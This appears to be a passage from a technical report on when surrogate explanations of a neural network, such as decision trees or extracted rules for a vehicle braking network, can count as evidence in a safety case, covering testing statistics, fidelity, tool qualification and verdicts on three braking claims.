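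Suppose the braking network's hazard region covers distances up to 20 m and closing speeds from 5 to 30 m/s. It can be divided into 500 cells of 1 m by 1 m/s. For a single cell, about 300 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. But with 500 cells, some bad ones would probably pass by luck. To be 95% confident that every cell meets the 1% limit, engineers would need about 920 tests without a failure in each, or 460,000 in total. This is feasible with two inputs, but six inputs with 20 steps each would give 64 million cells.

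*The Explainability Trilemma* reports a theorem by Shrisha Rao that an explanation simpler than a model must disagree with it on some input. The theorem measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the outputs, so a large network with simple behaviour can still have a short, exact surrogate. The three exact rules for the tiny braking network are an example. For most networks, though, engineers should assume that disagreements exist and find out whether any fall in the hazard region.

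Random tests are a poor way to find disagreements between the surrogate and the original model, as the earlier email network example showed. A convincing search would concentrate on the hazard region, with a record of the method, the time spent and every disagreement found. Ideally, someone other than the surrogate's builders would do the search, though this last condition is a synthesis.

Engineers should fix the surrogate before they see the test inputs, and should keep each encounter entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Keeping test data separate is ordinary statistical practice, which this report extends to surrogates. The inflated fidelity estimates for Johansson and colleagues' trees show why it matters. Priyadershi and colleagues assigned each of their 1,996 driving clips entirely to one set or the other, so nearly identical moments from one drive could not appear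 in both.

### Testing reasons and added value

A surrogate that describes why a network behaves as it does should predict what happens when someone changes the inputs or the network's internal values. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies this idea in FAX, a method that makes an AI agent check its claims against the model before explaining a decision. According to the paper, "verified" claims are only local, because FAX can miss factors that its tools cannot test.

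To meet the criterion, engineers should write down the surrogate's predictions before they run the network. Some should predict that a change will not affect the network's output, since a surrogate that predicts an effect from every change is easy to confirm. The test inputs should come from the region the claim covers, because a surrogate that passes on familiar inputs can still fail on new ones.

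A surrogate should add something to plain testing. This requirement comes from the CHIVE study, in which AI predictors did no better with interpretability tools than with the transcript alone. A developer could test for this in a similar way, by asking two groups of engineers to predict the network's behaviour in new situations and giving the surrogate to only one group. A surrogate can also meet the requirement by supplying something that tests cannot, such as a precise rule for a verifier to prove.

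### Versions, tools and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on language models that another company maintains and can update without the application owner's control. As a result, the owner cannot assume that the system still matches the one in the safety case. Anyone who offers a surrogate as evidence should therefore identify the system's exact weights, input processing and hardware, and say which changes require a new extraction.

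Hardware matters because computers round numbers. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic could fail on the vehicle's own computer if the network's score is only just above the braking threshold. Delseny and colleagues raise this concern but leave it outside the scope of their white paper.

EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval, known as qualification, if someone independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output in safety work without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle could also cover software that extracts rules, but that extension is our inference. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI.

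Under this principle, if a separate verifier proved that the braking rule holds for the network, engineers would need to trust the verifier but not the program that proposed the rule. If nobody has checked a decision tree against the network, engineers can trust the tree only as much as they trust the program that produced it.

The last criterion comes from the defeaters in the Assurance 2.0 method. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a companion post to *The Explainability Trilemma*, offers four questions that help to find them:

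- What does the explanation method trade away?
- Under what conditions is the simplification reliable?
- What would cause those conditions to break?
- What evidence shows that they currently hold?

The case for accepting a surrogate should address failures already seen in surrogates of the same kind. For a decision tree, engineers should show that no leaf with high agreement contains a small cluster of dangerous errors. For a cross-layer transcoder, they should check whether it skips steps in the model's computation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) also suggests checking that different methods give the same explanation of one model, and that explanations differ between models. An explanation that stays the same when engineers substitute an untrained network fails the second check.

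### Verdicts on three braking claims

Suppose engineers have a full-sized braking network and the surrogate from the first section, with its thresholds of 20 m and 5 m/s. They run both on 30,000 independent inputs from normal driving, about 150 of which are in the hazard region. The two models agree on 99.2% of inputs. The engineers also know the right decision for each input, so they can count the errors: the network is wrong on 60 inputs and the surrogate on 210.

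The claim that the network brakes correctly on average is acceptable, but the surrogate adds no support for it. The direct tests give an error rate of 0.2%, with an upper limit of about 0.25% at 95% confidence. An argument through the surrogate has to add the surrogate's error rate of 0.7% to its 0.8% rate of disagreement with the network. The total is 1.5%, six times that limit, before allowing for sampling error. The claim still needs evidence that the 30,000 inputs resemble the roads where the vehicle will drive, and that someone will notice if this changes.

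The average could also hide a high error rate in the hazard region. If 30 of the 60 errors were in that region, the network would be failing there about a fifth of the time. Burton notes that a requirement can also limit successive errors, which would suit a brake because several missed frames in a row are much more dangerous than the same number spread over a year.

This evidence does not support the claim that the network always brakes in the hazard region. The surrogate always brakes there, but only because its rule requires it. Even if the network had braked on all 150 hazardous inputs, it could still fail to brake on up to 2% of such inputs. The engineers have no proof that the rule holds for the network itself. The interval method supplied that proof for the tiny braking network, so the same claim would be acceptable for that network's calculation.

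If a verifier runs out of time on the full-sized network, the engineers could divide the hazard region into cells, test each one and make the weaker claim that the failure rate is below a stated limit in every cell. Either way, they need separate evidence that the distance and speed reaching the network are correct, because a proof about an object at 10 m does not help if the radar measures it at 40 m.

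The claim that the network brakes because of distance and speed is too vague to accept, since it could mean two things. The first is that no other input affects the decision. If the network receives only distance and closing speed, this is true without any testing. If it also receives the object's height or the brightness of the scene, the engineers have to vary those while holding distance and speed fixed. The surrogate cannot settle this because it includes only distance and speed, whatever the network uses.

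The claim could also mean that the network combines distance and speed as the surrogate does. But in the first section's example, the network brakes for an object 30 m away and the surrogate does not, which refutes this reading. An explanation based on time to collision fits better.

Even the better explanation, that the decision follows time to collision, does not always hold for the tiny network when objects are closer than 3 m. Engineers could therefore accept it for that network only for objects at least 3 m away. Before accepting it for the full-sized network, they would need to search for similar exceptions. If they also claimed that the network calculates time to collision internally, they would have to find the units responsible and show that changing them changes the decision as predicted.

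### How strict to be

Few surrogates would meet all ten criteria, and there is disagreement about whether the rest belong in a safety case at all.

Those who would accept weaker explanations can fairly argue that most evidence about neural networks is weak. Burton argues that black-box tests will typically not be enough alone, and that engineers should combine several kinds of evidence, including inspection of a model's internals. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanations to inspecting a physical structure, because they can show why a model behaves as it does and not only how well it did on past tests. For example, an engineer might find that a network relies on a meaningless feature, which a test score might never show.

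Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a network is sound, and then sees a result that is three times as likely for a sound network as for a faulty one. The reviewer's confidence should rise to 96.4%. Three such results, if independent, should raise it from 90% to 99.6%.

Priyadershi and colleagues found a practical reason not to exclude weaker methods. They studied how seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and brightness, affected the path planned by a driving model. A causal model, which had the right type of output under their criteria, linked only three of the seven to changes in the path. Simply comparing disturbed inputs with clean ones revealed an effect for all seven. SHAP, which failed many of the criteria, still placed the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of cases where the driving model's written reasoning gave no warning.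 They would allow such methods as supporting evidence, provided that nobody treats them as the main causal evidence. (Disturbing an input and measuring the result is arguably an experiment, so the clean comparison says less in favour of correlational methods than they suggest.)

The opposing view is that a misleading explanation is worse than none. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* argues that a misleading explanation creates the appearance of understanding, and that the usual output of a local surrogate does not show how much the surrogate differs from the model. The post cites a 2022 study of attention weights, which people often read as showing what supports a model's answer. Of the features with the most attention, 28% to 48% had the opposite influence to the one that reading suggests. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* adds that fluent explanations can make unreliable results seem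 trustworthy, and that users may then reduce their oversight.

In the calculation above, if all three results came from one flawed surrogate, they would be worth little more than a single result. A reviewer who counted them as independent would put the chance of a fault at 0.4% when it was about 3.6%. Agreement between methods is not conclusive, because methods can agree for the wrong reasons, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* warns.

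The permissive view is sound in principle, because a weak explanation does no harm to a reviewer who gives it the right weight. The strict view is about what people do in practice, and it is more persuasive when the explanation looks like the safety requirement, as a short rule about braking does. The stakes also matter. EASA (2026) calls for assurance effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance, which would allow more latitude for a parking aid than for an emergency brake.

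One way to apply this, again a synthesis, is to delete the explanation from the safety case and see whether the main claim still has enough support. If it does, the explanation can stay as supporting evidence; otherwise, it has to meet the criteria. A SHAP ranking could accompany a proof that the network always brakes in the hazard region, but it could not replace the proof or justify running fewer tests.
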